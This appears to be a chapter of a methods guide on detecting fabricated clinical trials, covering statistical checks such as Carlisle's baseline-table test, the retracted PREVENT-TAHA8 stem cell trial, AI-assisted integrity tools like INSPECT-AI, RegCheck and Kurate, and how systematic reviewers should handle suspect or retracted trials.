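In most trials, the number of people analysed plus the number lost to follow-up should equal the number randomised. In another bayesma example, 150 people were assigned to a treatment, 142 were analysed and 5 were lost, which leaves 3 unaccounted for. They may have withdrawn consent or turned out to be ineligible, and the paper may mention them elsewhere.

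A sum above 150 could also be innocent, because some teams estimate missing results statistically and count those people as both lost and analysed. That practice would not explain a paper that reports 155 people analysed out of 150 randomised. The reader should repeat the check for each outcome, since different people may have missed different measurements.

Equal groups look reassuring, but simple randomisation rarely produces them. It works like tossing a coin for each participant. For an even number of participants, n, the chance of an exact tie is:

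$$P(\text{tie}) = \binom{n}{n/2}\frac{1}{2^n} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

Simple randomisation splits 200 participants into two equal groups 5.6% of the time, so the Harbour trial's two groups of 100 are unremarkable. If one team published five trials of this size that used simple randomisation, the chance of equal groups in all five would be about 1 in 1.8 million.

Many teams, however, avoid simple randomisation. Some use blocked randomisation, which keeps group sizes nearly equal by assigning, for example, two of every four participants to each treatment. In *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019) describe 13 trials that their group had run. Twelve used blocks, and the other used minimisation, in which a program chooses each assignment to keep the groups balanced. Equal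 group sizes are therefore suspicious only if the paper describes simple randomisation, and even then usually only across several trials.

### What chance predicts for a baseline table

Most trial reports include a baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so p-values calculated for each row should follow a uniform distribution. About a tenth should fall below 0.1, a tenth above 0.9 and the rest evenly in between.

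People who invent data often make the groups too similar, so that the trial looks well balanced, and the p-values for differences between the groups cluster near 1. Others don't realise how small chance differences should be and make the groups too different, which produces p-values near 0. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the baseline tables of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, were very unlikely to have come from random assignment. After an investigation, journals retracted 172 of Fujii's papers.

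Carlisle's test combines the p-values from one trial into a single figure. Klang and Olsson describe the steps. The reader calculates each row's p-value by two or three methods and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which gives the authors some benefit of the doubt. Stouffer's method then converts each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and combines the k scores:

$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

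Six rows with p-values of 0.93, 0.81, 0.95, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.95 are each unremarkable alone, but together they are unlikely. Their z-scores are 1.48, 0.88, 1.64, 1.55, 1.04 and 1.64, which add up to 8.23. Dividing by the square root of 6 gives 3.36, and chance would produce groups this similar about once in 2,600 trials. bayesma uses the same six values as an example but combines them with Fisher's method, which gives odds of about 1 in 23,000. Such odds are rough because they depend on the method used to combine the p-values.

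*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) later applied the test to 5,087 trials. A combined p-value below 0.05 or above 0.95 counts as extreme, and 10% of trials should have one by chance alone.

| Trials | Number | Extreme results |
|---|---|---|
| Carlisle, not retracted | 5,015 | 15.2% |
| Carlisle, retracted | 72 | 43% |
| Klang and Olsson | 568 | 26.2% |

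The test missed more than half of the 72 retracted trials, though journals had retracted some of them over ethics approval rather than false data. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it flagged only 8 of the retracted trials, seven of them by Fujii, along with 82 trials that nobody had retracted.

In Klang and Olsson's sample, 18.3% of trials had groups that were too different and only 7.9% had groups that were too similar. Mislabelled figures can easily make groups look too different, so their higher figure does not mean that a quarter of trials are false.

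#### Mislabelled and rounded figures

Authors often confuse the SD with the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group's size. Suppose two groups of 100 have average ages of 61.3 and 60.9 years, each with an SD of 12. The p-value is 0.81, and the standard error in each group is 1.2. If the authors report 1.2 as the SD, the recalculated p-value drops to 0.02. Reporting the SD as the standard error has the opposite effect and makes the groups look too similar. Klang and Olsson estimated that this confusion could explain 32 of their 149 extreme results, which would leave 20.6% of trials with extreme values.

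Rounding can also create false alarms. If the authors had rounded the ages to whole years, both averages would be 61 and the p-value would be exactly 1. A p-value of 1 has an infinite z-score, so software has to adjust it before combining it with others. Bolland and colleagues found that p-values calculated from rounded figures were above 0.9 too often, mainly because of identical averages. They recommend comparing suspect trials with genuine ones that have rounded figures, rather than with a uniform distribution. Mol and colleagues did this for the 14 trials they examined.

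#### Correlated variables

Stouffer's formula treats each row as separate evidence. But if one group happens to be heavier, it will probably have higher blood pressure too, and the test then counts much of the same difference twice. When every pair of z-scores has a correlation of r, the divisor should be:

$$\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}$$

If r is 0.4, the six p-values above give odds of 1 in 38 instead of 1 in 2,600. For r to be that high, the variables themselves would need a correlation of at least 0.63, because a p-value doesn't show which group has the higher average.

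Researchers disagree about how much correlation between baseline variables matters. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* disputes Bolland and colleagues' earlier claim that correlation is harmless if it is consistent across trials. Bolland and colleagues replied with data from their 13 trials, in which 77% of the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.2. When they simulated stronger correlations, the pooled p-values from many trials stayed close to uniform. But when they selected simulated trials in which the groups differed in age, strong correlation made the other variables differ as well.

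Both sides can be right, because correlation changes how p-values cluster within a trial more than it changes their overall distribution. Correlation is therefore a bigger problem for judging one trial than for judging a large set. Klang and Olsson's results fit this explanation. Extreme results appeared in 34.6% of trials with more than seven baseline variables and 18.9% of the others. When they assumed a correlation of 0.6 between all the variables in each trial, the overall share of trials with extreme results fell from 26.2% to 12.5%.

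#### Skewed data and stratified randomisation

Some measurements, such as length of hospital stay, are skewed because a few patients have very high values. In *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, Bland (2013) simulated pairs of groups with highly skewed data. Only 3.7% of the p-values were below 0.05, and too many fell between 0.1 and 0.4. Yes-or-no data produced an uneven distribution of p-values even with 1,000 people in each group. Bland concluded that nobody should use the uniform distribution to check randomisation. Bolland and colleagues think the simulated data were more extreme than data from real trials. In their own trials, 42% of the variables clearly departed from a bell curve, yet the p-values for those variables were roughly uniform.

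Stratified randomisation makes some groups more alike than chance would. A team that stratifies by age randomises older and younger patients separately, so the groups end up with similar ages. Senn's (2017) commentary on Carlisle's work, *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, opens with the statistician Ronald Fisher's rule that when the design of an experiment removes a source of variation, the calculation of error must leave it out too. Carlisle's test does not leave it out, but the effect seems to be small. Bolland and colleagues found slightly fewer low p-values with stratification and minimisation, and Klang and Olsson found no significant difference. A reader can also leave the stratified variables out of the test.

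#### An alternative to the p-value test

Barnett developed a different test, based on the spread of the t values in a table, that can include yes-or-no data. He compared it with a test of whether the p-values are uniformly distributed, using 500 simulated trials of each kind.

| Simulated trials | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, continuous data with little rounding | 6.0% | 0% |
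| Honest, heavily rounded | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Honest, skewed | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Honest, small groups with yes-or-no data | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, strongly correlated | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Groups made too different | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Groups made too similar | 95.0% | 16.0% |

Barnett's test raises far fewer false alarms but misses most tables in which someone has copied half the values from one group to the other. It does better when applied to several trials by the same author. Barnett tried it on ten trials by Yuhji Saitoh that Carlisle and a colleague had already identified as problematic. From the first trial onwards, it gave a probability of almost 1 that something was wrong.

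### What the participants' records add

If someone pastes each patient's record into a trial's spreadsheet three more times, the average stays the same and the SD barely changes, but the standard error halves. A difference with a p-value of 0.30 then appears to have a p-value of about 0.04. The published table may still look normal, but the individual participant data would show the copies.

This kind of check exposed problems in PREVENT-TAHA8, a trial of stem cell treatment after a heart attack, with more than 400 patients in Shiraz, Iran. *The BMJ* published the trial and its dataset on 29 October 2025, and *New Scientist* called it the strongest evidence yet that stem cells can help the heart repair itself.

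Readers found problems within days. According to Retraction Watch's *Sleuths flag ‘complete mismatch’ in data of BMJ stem cell study*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop noticed that the trial was described as enrolling only people under 65, but its dataset included 127 older patients. Nick Brown, who had helped devise GRIM, then found that almost all the values repeated every 101 records. If the whole file followed that pattern, it would contain only about 100 different patients.

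Chance cannot plausibly explain hundreds of matches that are all exactly 101 rows apart. Suppose two unrelated patients have a 1 in 60,000 chance of sharing the same age, sex, height and weight. A file of 400 patients contains 79,800 possible pairs, so one or two matches would be unsurprising. A reader can look for regularly spaced matches by comparing each row with the next one, then with the row two places down, and so on, and counting the matches at each distance.

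Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts cardiac stem cell paper* reports that the dataset also had surprisingly many whole-number heights and weights. This is much weaker evidence, because busy staff often round measurements. The journal issued an expression of concern on 12 November, two weeks after publication, and later retracted the paper. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* lists the ages and a discrepancy in the number of participants among the reasons.

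Repeated rows can have an innocent cause. Some spreadsheets have a row for each visit, so the same patient appears several times. Someone may also damage a file while merging or sorting it. The authors can check the cause against the original records, if they still have them. In PREVENT-TAHA8, the mismatch in ages would have needed an explanation even if the repeats were a copying accident.

### Telling error from fraud

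Reviewers can reject a result without knowing whether error or fraud produced it. The size of an anomaly is a poor guide to which one did. In 43 of the unretracted trials in Carlisle's 2017 study, the probability of the baseline table arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁵. A labelling mistake can easily produce such a figure. In a trial with 100 people per group, reporting the standard error as the standard deviation makes the t statistic calculated from the table ten times too large, so a chance difference with a t of 1 appears to have a t of 10. Most people who invent data want it to look normal, so they would avoid a difference that large.

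Reviewers can learn more by checking whether one simple correction removes the problem. If swapping the SD and the standard error makes the whole table plausible, the authors probably mislabelled a column. An error is a less likely explanation when several unrelated checks fail, or when the same figures appear in trials of different patients. Mol and colleagues looked for repeated figures by comparing the averages, SDs, percentages and test results of every pair of trials. Reviewers still cannot tell from the published figures who was responsible or whether they acted deliberately.

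### Software for these checks

Most of the software is free, and much of it runs in R.

| Software | What it checks | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| scrutiny | Averages and SDs, with GRIM and GRIMMER | Average, SD and number of participants |
| rsprite2 | The same, and it can reconstruct data that would fit the figures | The same, plus the limits of the scale |
| statcheck | P-values | The text of the paper |
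| bayesma | GRIM, participant counts, p-values and baseline tables | A table of figures from each trial |
| Barnett's online app | Baseline tables | The baseline table |
| integrity | Individual participant data, including repeated and implausible values | The trial's spreadsheet and a description of its columns |

These programs depend on the user to choose suitable variables. bayesma's demonstration, which uses simulated trials, applies GRIM to scores on a visual analogue scale, where patients mark their pain as a point on a line. The 2026 commentary on GRIM lists such scores as unsuitable for the test. bayesma automates four of INSPECT-SR's 21 checks, and a person has to enter the judgements for the rest.

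Errors in copying numbers from a paper can also look like problems with the trial. Barnett wrote a program to extract baseline tables automatically and ran his test on 2,245 trials. The test flagged the groups as too different in 18.3% of trials and too similar in 3.6%. The three most extreme "too different" results all came from extraction errors. In one trial, the program read "15,170 (7,213)" as three numbers because of the commas; in another, it mistook percentages for averages; and in the third, it misread the column layout. Reviewers should therefore check the extracted figures against the paper before asking the authors to explain them.

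## How far language models can do the integrity assessment

Software can look up a retraction or test an average, but a person still has to find the figures, read the registration and decide what an anomaly means. Language models can do some of the reading. INSPECT-SR's 21 checks fall roughly into three groups, according to who or what can carry out most of each check.

| Who or what does most of the work | INSPECT-SR checks |
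|---|---|
| Ordinary code (5 checks) | Retractions, other notices, group sizes, impossible averages or variances, statistical errors |
| A model that gathers facts for a person (10 checks) | The authors' other papers, ethics approval, timing of registration, differences between the registered plan and the paper, copied or out-of-place text, participants who don't fit the eligibility criteria, disagreements between figures, tables and text, participant counts, disagreements between publications, other contradictions |
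| A person with judgement or outside information (6 checks) | Speed of recruitment, whether the study was practicable, altered or reused figures, plausibility of the baseline data, dropouts and effects |

The tasks for code, language models and people overlap. For example, code can calculate how unusual a baseline table is, but a person has to decide whether a mislabelled column explains it. Code also depends on correct input, since one misread digit can make a genuine trial fail the GRIM test. It makes sense for the model to copy each number with a link to its source, for code to do the arithmetic, and for a person to check any failure against the paper.

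A model can find the Harbour trial's recruitment dates in seconds, but a person may have to ask the hospital whether it admits enough patients to have filled the trial between those dates.

### A tool built on INSPECT-SR

*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECT-AI, which helps with four of the 21 checks. A reviewer uploads the trial report as a PDF, and Gemini 2.0 Flash finds the registration number and recruitment dates, with a short explanation for each. The program then searches the Retraction Watch database, two sources of trial registrations, and PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

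The program uses fixed rules, not the language model, to turn these facts into suggested answers. For example, it suggests a concern if the team registered the trial after recruitment began. The reviewer can accept or change each suggestion and makes the final judgement.

Thirteen volunteers tried the tool in late 2025. Together with members of the project team, they completed 140 assessments of 95 papers. Reviewers agreed with 444 of the 514 suggested answers (86%). Some papers had more than one reviewer, so the researchers could also compare reviewers with each other.

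| Check | Answers on which the reviewer and the tool disagreed | Papers on which the reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 11 of 129 (9%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Other notices | 5 of 127 (4%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Authors' other papers | 20 of 128 (16%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Registration | 34 of 130 (26%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The 86% measures agreement, and accuracy may be lower because the reviewers saw the tool's suggestion before answering. Publishers' firewalls block the tool, so it can miss a retraction that appears only on the journal's website. Under the tool's instructions, reviewers should check the website themselves, but Markovic and colleagues suspect that some accepted the suggestion without checking. The sample was also unusual because the organisers had supplied papers with known problems.

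Some of the tool's mistakes were easy for a person to fix. It flagged one author who shared a name with a computer engineer in the Retraction Watch database. It also raised a concern about a correction that only added a missing acknowledgement. Registration was harder for everyone to assess. The overall verdicts varied too, and eight assessments of one paper ranged from no concerns to serious concerns.

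INSPECT-AI does not yet run any of the 11 checks on a trial's results. It would therefore find no problem with the Harbour trial if the author had registered it on time and had a clean record. There is also little to compare it with. Markovic and colleagues cite one earlier experiment, in which Au and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to automate part of the TRACT checklist.

### Comparing a paper with its registration

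Reviewers often don't compare a paper with its registered plan because doing so is slow. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The paper's tool, also called RegCheck, does much of the reading needed for this comparison.

The user chooses which features to compare, such as the main outcome or the number of participants. RegCheck splits both documents into short passages and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to each feature. A language model then uses those passages to label each feature "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". Each label links to the exact text, so the user can check it.

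RegCheck's developers illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. Its registered main outcome was the average change in blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a threshold. The paper also excludes patients with kidney function below 45, although the registered limit was 30. A tired reader could easily miss either change. RegCheck also flags the trial for enrolling 212 people instead of 300, although the paper explains that recruitment was slow. The user has to decide which differences matter.

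Cummins and colleagues give several reasons not to upload the same two documents to a chatbot. Small changes in the wording or format of a request can change the answer, and companies change their models without notice. If a chatbot compares several features in one reply, a mistake about the first can affect the rest, so RegCheck asks about each one separately. Reviewers may also be handling confidential manuscripts.

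RegCheck's developers are still evaluating its accuracy. They say it will be endorsed in the next version of INSPECT-SR. Even a perfect comparison of a paper with its registration would not detect a forgery if the forger wrote the two to match.

### Extracting numbers for the statistical checks

Most of the statistical checks need figures from the paper, and models still make mistakes when extracting them. In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) describe a system that combines fixed rules with language models to grade studies. They tested its extraction on 60 trial documents that experts had already annotated.

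For trial protocols, Kurate's answers matched the experts' in 221 of 242 cases (91%). For published results, they matched in 294 of 370 (79%). Accuracy varied widely with the kind of number:

| Item in the published results | Matches with the experts |
|---|---|
| P-values | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Effect sizes | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summary statistics | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Confidence intervals | 19 of 30 (63%) |
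| Percentages and proportions | 10 of 16 (62%) |

Some of the mismatches arose because 88 of the benchmark's 120 passages with numerical results contained more than one number, so the right answer was sometimes unclear. But a program that ran GRIM on these figures without a human check would probably produce many false alarms, as Barnett's automated test of baseline tables did.

### What happened when ChatGPT judged discredited papers

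Asking a model for its opinion of a paper is simpler than running separate checks, but it works badly. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a 2025 experiment by Mike Thelwall's team at the University of Sheffield. The team collected 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious criticism. They gave ChatGPT each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the article's quality against standard guidelines.

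None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the specific concerns, and only five noted that the study was part of a controversy. ChatGPT rated most of the articles as internationally excellent or world-leading. It found weaknesses in the methods of some lower-rated articles, but these were unrelated to the reasons for the retractions or corrections.

The researchers did not ask ChatGPT whether an article had been retracted, because they thought an ordinary user wouldn't. They separately asked it whether claims from retracted articles were true. Almost two-thirds of the answers described the claim as likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% described it as false.

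The experiment shows that a high quality score from a chatbot is no evidence that a study is genuine. An abstract rarely contains the evidence that a study is false, so a person who read only the abstracts might also have rated these articles highly. The experiment didn't test how well a model would do with the full paper, the registration and a list of checks.

Language models can also be unreliable at flagging suspect papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test that gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, all by authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of Joachim Boldt's retracted papers. They wrongly labelled almost 18% of his unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other J. Boldts. They may have relied partly on his reputation. A reviewer may reasonably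 check an author's work more closely after many retractions, but still needs to know which of the papers have retraction notices.

### Rating risk of bias and reporting

Researchers have tested models much more often on assessing risk of bias and completeness of reporting than on assessing integrity. Those two tasks also involve reading a trial report and answering a fixed list of questions, so the results give some idea of how well models might assess integrity.

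*ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with experts who had used RoB 2 to assess 245 trials in children. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.71 when given the whole paper. The models did well on questions about randomisation, whose answers are usually stated in the trial report. They did worse on questions that required calculating dropout rates or knowing about outside documents.

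The models were also too cautious, and the strongest ones often answered "no information" when the information was there. In a separate set of 276 trials, the automated pipeline rated 101 at high risk, while people who reviewed and edited its answers rated only 47 at high risk. The pipeline used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the reviewers replaced 42% of its answers. But human assessments are an imperfect standard. When two people independently assessed 20 of the trials with the tool's help, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.40.

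*Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) found a similar pattern in 100 trials, using Cochrane's older tool. Two small GPT-5 models working together reached a kappa of 0.60 when judging how the investigators generated the random sequence. On selective reporting, a pair of open models had a kappa of about zero. Selective reporting is hard to judge without the trial's plan, and the models had only the published paper. The low kappa may also be partly a statistical effect, because the human reviewers had given 89% of the trials the same rating.

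Models are better at checking whether a report contains the required details. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (2026) breaks the reporting guidelines for trials into 119 questions, such as whether the report gives a particular detail of the randomisation. Agreement between a system using GPT-5 and the human answers was 0.80 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.78 between two people answering independently. The result depends on the system, though. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) found only modest performance overall. The models were best at recognising items that authors had reported well.

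### Why complete reporting can favour a fake

A model that treats missing details as a warning sign may give a forger a better rating than an honest author. The forger can supply every detail that the reporting guidelines require, while the honest author may leave some out or no longer have the records.

Automated exclusion would make this worse. Suppose a pipeline keeps the false Harbour trial but drops the second trial in the example, which is genuine, because its authors forgot to describe the random sequence. The Harbour trial's share of the weight in the meta-analysis then rises from 13% to 20%, and the pooled risk ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.73 (0.54 to 0.99), which increases the apparent benefit.

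Kurate's grades carry some of this risk. Kurate scores papers on statistical power, whether the design supports a causal conclusion, registration, selective reporting, measurement, advance planning of the analysis, transparency and conflicts of interest. A careful forger could score well on all eight. Kurate also collects retractions and PubPeer comments, and it can exclude a paper for a serious problem whatever its grade, as it did with 72 of the 280 papers it had graded A. Vowels and Cummins tested how accurately Kurate extracts information, but they did not test whether its grades separate genuine trials from false ones.

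No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly models are biased towards well-written reports of fake trials. This is another reason to record evidence against the data separately from missing details.

### What a paper-mill flag means

Another approach is to train a model on papers already known to be false. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) used BERT, a small language model that sorts text into categories, in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Paper mills often reuse templates, so the researchers expected paper mill titles and abstracts to share recognisable wording.

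Researchers developed and tested a classifier on 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and the same number of presumably genuine cancer papers, and it was 91% accurate. They then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% by 2022, according to Lacsina, in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*.

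The share of flagged papers that actually came from paper mills can be well below the classifier's 91% accuracy, because half the test set was paper-mill articles and the published literature probably contains a much smaller share. Suppose the classifier catches 87% of paper-mill articles and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, which gives 91% accuracy on the test set. A flag rate of 9.87% would then mean that about 6% of cancer papers came from paper mills and nearly half of the flags were wrong. If it instead catches 84% and wrongly flags 2%, the accuracy is the same, but fewer than a fifth of the flags are wrong.

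The choice of genuine papers adds to the uncertainty. Most came from Nordic institutions, leading journals or highly cited Taiwanese research, so the classifier had few examples of ordinary honest work from elsewhere. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Some of those flags may reflect writing style, although the researchers included Chinese and Taiwanese papers to reduce this problem.

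Scancar and colleagues describe a flag as a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct. Lacsina reports that they compare the classifier to a spam filter and that three journals are testing it. An editor can use a flag to decide which manuscripts need a closer look, but a reviewer shouldn't exclude a study because of one.

The classifier is also unsuitable for trials. The researchers excluded papers that PubMed lists as clinical trials because they expected paper mills to use different templates for them, which would require a separate model. Even a version trained on trials would assess only the wording, and a lone author who invents data may not write like a paper mill.

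### AI-generated papers and datasets

Generative AI can produce fluent papers, images and tables of data, which makes fabrication easier. Scancar and colleagues warn that it could make paper mills harder to detect. They trained their classifier on older articles, and newer ones may not contain the same stock phrases. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-generated trials.

AI-written text is weak evidence that a trial is fabricated. Many honest researchers use language models to improve their English, and a person can invent data without help from AI. Reviewers need to know whether the trial took place, regardless of how the report was written.

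Invented datasets may also become harder to recognise as generated data improve. Copied records, like those in the stem cell trial from Shiraz, will still expose some false trials, but finding none will be less reassuring.

Evidence that the author doesn't control should be more reliable. A registry records when it received a trial's plan, and an ethics committee can confirm that it approved the study. A hospital may have records of the patients and the drug supply. A language model can list which of these a reviewer should request and draft the letters, but the check still depends on the institutions replying.

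### Running the checks on every trial

The strongest argument for automation is that most trials currently get no integrity assessment. At INSPECT-SR's median of 45 minutes per trial, one person would need about 2,900 hours to assess the 3,913 randomised trials in Kurate's collection.

Software can do part of this work cheaply. INSPECT-AI cost about $80 to run during its two-month pilot, including $77 for the server and $1.34 for the language model. Each additional paper cost less than 10 cents, so running its four checks on the 114 studies that otto-SR found for its Cochrane reviews would cost less than $12. People would still have to review the suggestions and do the other 17 checks.

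Checks that take little effort can also be repeated. A pipeline could search for new notices every week and compare each new trial's tables with those from thousands of other trials on any subject. It could find copies like those in the iron trials even if no single review included both papers.

People would still have many papers to review. Kurate accepted only 225 of its 4,347 papers outright and flagged another 1,835 (42%) for a person to check. Newer models should reduce that share, since they are likely to make fewer mistakes with tables and long documents than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both about two years old or older. But they will still need access to registrations, participant data and hospital records to judge whether a trial took place.

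A partly automated pipeline that reports "no concerns" after running only four checks can create false confidence. Its output should list the checks that nobody has done, so that a doctor reading the review doesn't mistake a search that found no retractions for a full integrity assessment.

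## Deciding what to do with a suspect trial, before and after publication

Suppose software flags the Harbour trial because its author registered it late and its one hospital seems to have enrolled 200 patients too quickly. The review team can write to the author, ask for the participant data, set the trial aside until the author answers, exclude it, or pool the results with and without it.

Cochrane's policy limits these options. As Bero summarizes it in *Trustworthiness of studies included in systematic reviews*, reviewers must leave out retracted studies, and also leave out problematic studies "unless problems are resolved". The policy dates from 2021, and many teams were slow to adopt it. In a sample of Cochrane reviews updated in 2022, only 13% clearly explained how the review team assessed or handled problematic studies.

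### From a letter to an exclusion

Wilkinson and colleagues advise reviewers to contact the authors about anything uncertain. Writing to them takes little effort and can clear a sound trial. It works best when reviewers ask for something the author can document, such as the ethics committee's reference number or the date each hospital began recruiting. A general assurance is worth much less, as Andrew Hill found with the largest ivermectin trial. The main drawback is delay, which a team can reduce by writing as soon as a trial passes screening and continuing with the rest of the review.

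The letter can also ask for the participant data, which may reveal copied patient records that don't show in a published table. But sharing the data may break promises the authors made to their patients, so a refusal is weak evidence of fabrication. Someone also has to check the data, and an extension of INSPECT-SR for this purpose, INSPECT-IPD, is in development.

Cochrane reviews list a study as "awaiting classification" when the team can't yet include or exclude it. In their ivermectin review, Weibel and colleagues excluded problematic trials and kept those with open questions in this category until someone could answer them. This lets a team avoid condemning a trial on incomplete evidence, but the trial's results stay out of the pooled estimate, just as if it had been excluded, and that can last for years if its authors never reply. A team can set a date for reconsidering these trials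 and state how many participants they contain.

Cochrane requires reviewers to exclude retracted studies whatever the reason for the retraction, because a published notice may omit some of the reasons, for example after legal arguments. Software can apply that rule easily, but the rule will sometimes remove sound data, as when a journal retracts a paper over a dispute about authorship. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend also excluding unretracted trials that are finally judged to have "serious concerns". If that judgment is wrong, the review loses real patients' results and may damage the trial author's reputation. Bero lists false accusations among the risks. The published reason for exclusion should therefore describe the problem, such as conflicting recruitment dates, without guessing at a motive.

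For trials with only "some concerns", Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with a different choice of trials. In the Harbour example, the result is statistically significant only with the trial included. Readers can see how much the result depends on the doubtful trial, but anyone who wants the drug to work can quote the significant result, so the protocol should name the main analysis in advance. A trial with serious concerns should be excluded rather than handled with a sensitivity analysis, because an average that includes invented deaths is no use to a doctor.

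### How often a flag is right

Nobody has reliably measured the accuracy of integrity checks, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 6% of trials are false, and a check catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of sound trials. For 1,000 trials, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trials | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Sound trials | 94 | 846 | 940 |
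| All trials | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

Only 48 of the 142 flagged trials (34%) are false. The check is wrong about a small share of the sound trials, but there are almost 16 times as many sound trials as false ones, so the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. If p is the share of trials that are false, s the share of false trials the check catches and f the share of sound trials it flags, then:

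$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If 1% of all trials were false, about 7% of the trials flagged by a check would be false. If 25% of all trials were false, that share would rise to 73% with the same check. A flagged trial is therefore more likely to be false in a specialty where fabrication is common.

A team that excluded every flagged trial would lose about two sound trials for each false one it removed, and would still miss 12 false trials. A second check with the same accuracy, applied to the 142 flagged trials, would flag 38 of the false ones and 9 of the sound ones, so about 80% of the trials flagged twice would be false. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two checks that both penalise missing paperwork would often be wrong about the same trials, so the second should use different evidence, such as the participant data or confirmation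 from the ethics committee.

If false trials were spread at random, 78% of reviews with ten trials would have at least one flagged trial, so most teams would need a plan for dealing with one.

### What exclusion costs

The meta-analyses in the sample of Cochrane reviews used to develop INSPECT-SR had at most five trials each. Removing every trial that raised concerns left 22% of them with no trials. The figure was 33% for outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, and 12% for yes-or-no outcomes, such as death.

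Where some trials remained, the estimates became less precise. The standard error rose by an average of 5% for outcomes on a scale and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. A meta-analysis's standard error rises by 19% when it loses about 29% of its weight. No result gained or lost statistical significance.

A meta-analysis left empty because every trial was excluded does not show that the treatment fails. The question is rightly left open if the trials were false, but if they were genuine and poorly documented, patients may miss out on a treatment that works. Reviewers can reduce this risk by describing each excluded trial and stating what evidence would let them include it.

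### Choosing exclusions after seeing the results

A determined reviewer can find a fault in almost any trial. Reviewers could fault more than half of the trials in the same Cochrane sample on registration alone. If they look for faults only in trials whose results they dislike, they may be able to defend each exclusion and still produce a biased review.

Suppose ten sound trials of equal size test a drug that has no effect on deaths, and each trial's log risk ratio has a standard error of 0.3. By chance, some trials favour the drug and others favour the placebo, and together they average a risk ratio of about 1.00. If reviewers find reasons to drop the two least favourable trials, the other eight will average about 0.91, so the drug will appear to prevent 9% of deaths. Sceptics who dropped the two most favourable trials would get about 1.10, an apparent increase in deaths.

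A team can prevent most of this bias by naming its integrity tool and exclusion rules in the protocol, then applying the same checks to every eligible trial. Weibel and colleagues assessed integrity while deciding which trials were eligible. Assessors have to see each trial's results, because many of INSPECT-SR's checks concern those results, but they can finish every assessment before anyone pools the trials.

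Sometimes a problem with a trial comes to light late, as with the Elgazzar ivermectin trial. The review team shouldn't ignore the problem just because the protocol is fixed. It can run the same check on all the other trials, report the results with and without the suspect trial, and state when it decided how to handle that trial.

### Correcting a published review

Journals often retract a trial after a review has included it. Bakker and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers alerted systematic reviewers to retracted trials in their reviews. A year later, 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected.

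The researchers traced 27 retracted trials, mostly on osteoporosis, to 88 reviews and guidelines. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45. They sent emails about 86 of the 88 and received replies about 44, but only nine led to any public action within a year. Whether the findings were likely to change made no detectable difference to whether authors acted.

Some authors replied that their review was too old to reassess, although other papers were still citing most of those reviews. Others said they had no resources for a new analysis. Emailing up to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%, but did not detectably increase corrections. Copying in the journal's editor made no clear difference to replies or corrections. In five of the nine cases where a correction appeared, the original article had no link to it, so readers could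 easily miss it.

All 27 trials came from one research group, so authors in other fields might respond differently. But *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites a broader study that also found few corrections. Of 335 reviews and guidelines that cited a trial before it was retracted, 80% had used the trial as evidence and remained uncorrected, and only 3% had published a correction.

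#### Who is responsible

Bakker and colleagues say that a journal that retracts a trial should alert any journal that has published a review citing it. The review's authors should then correct the analysis or state that it needs no correction. They should also publish their data table from the start, so that someone else can redo the calculation if they are no longer working on the review.

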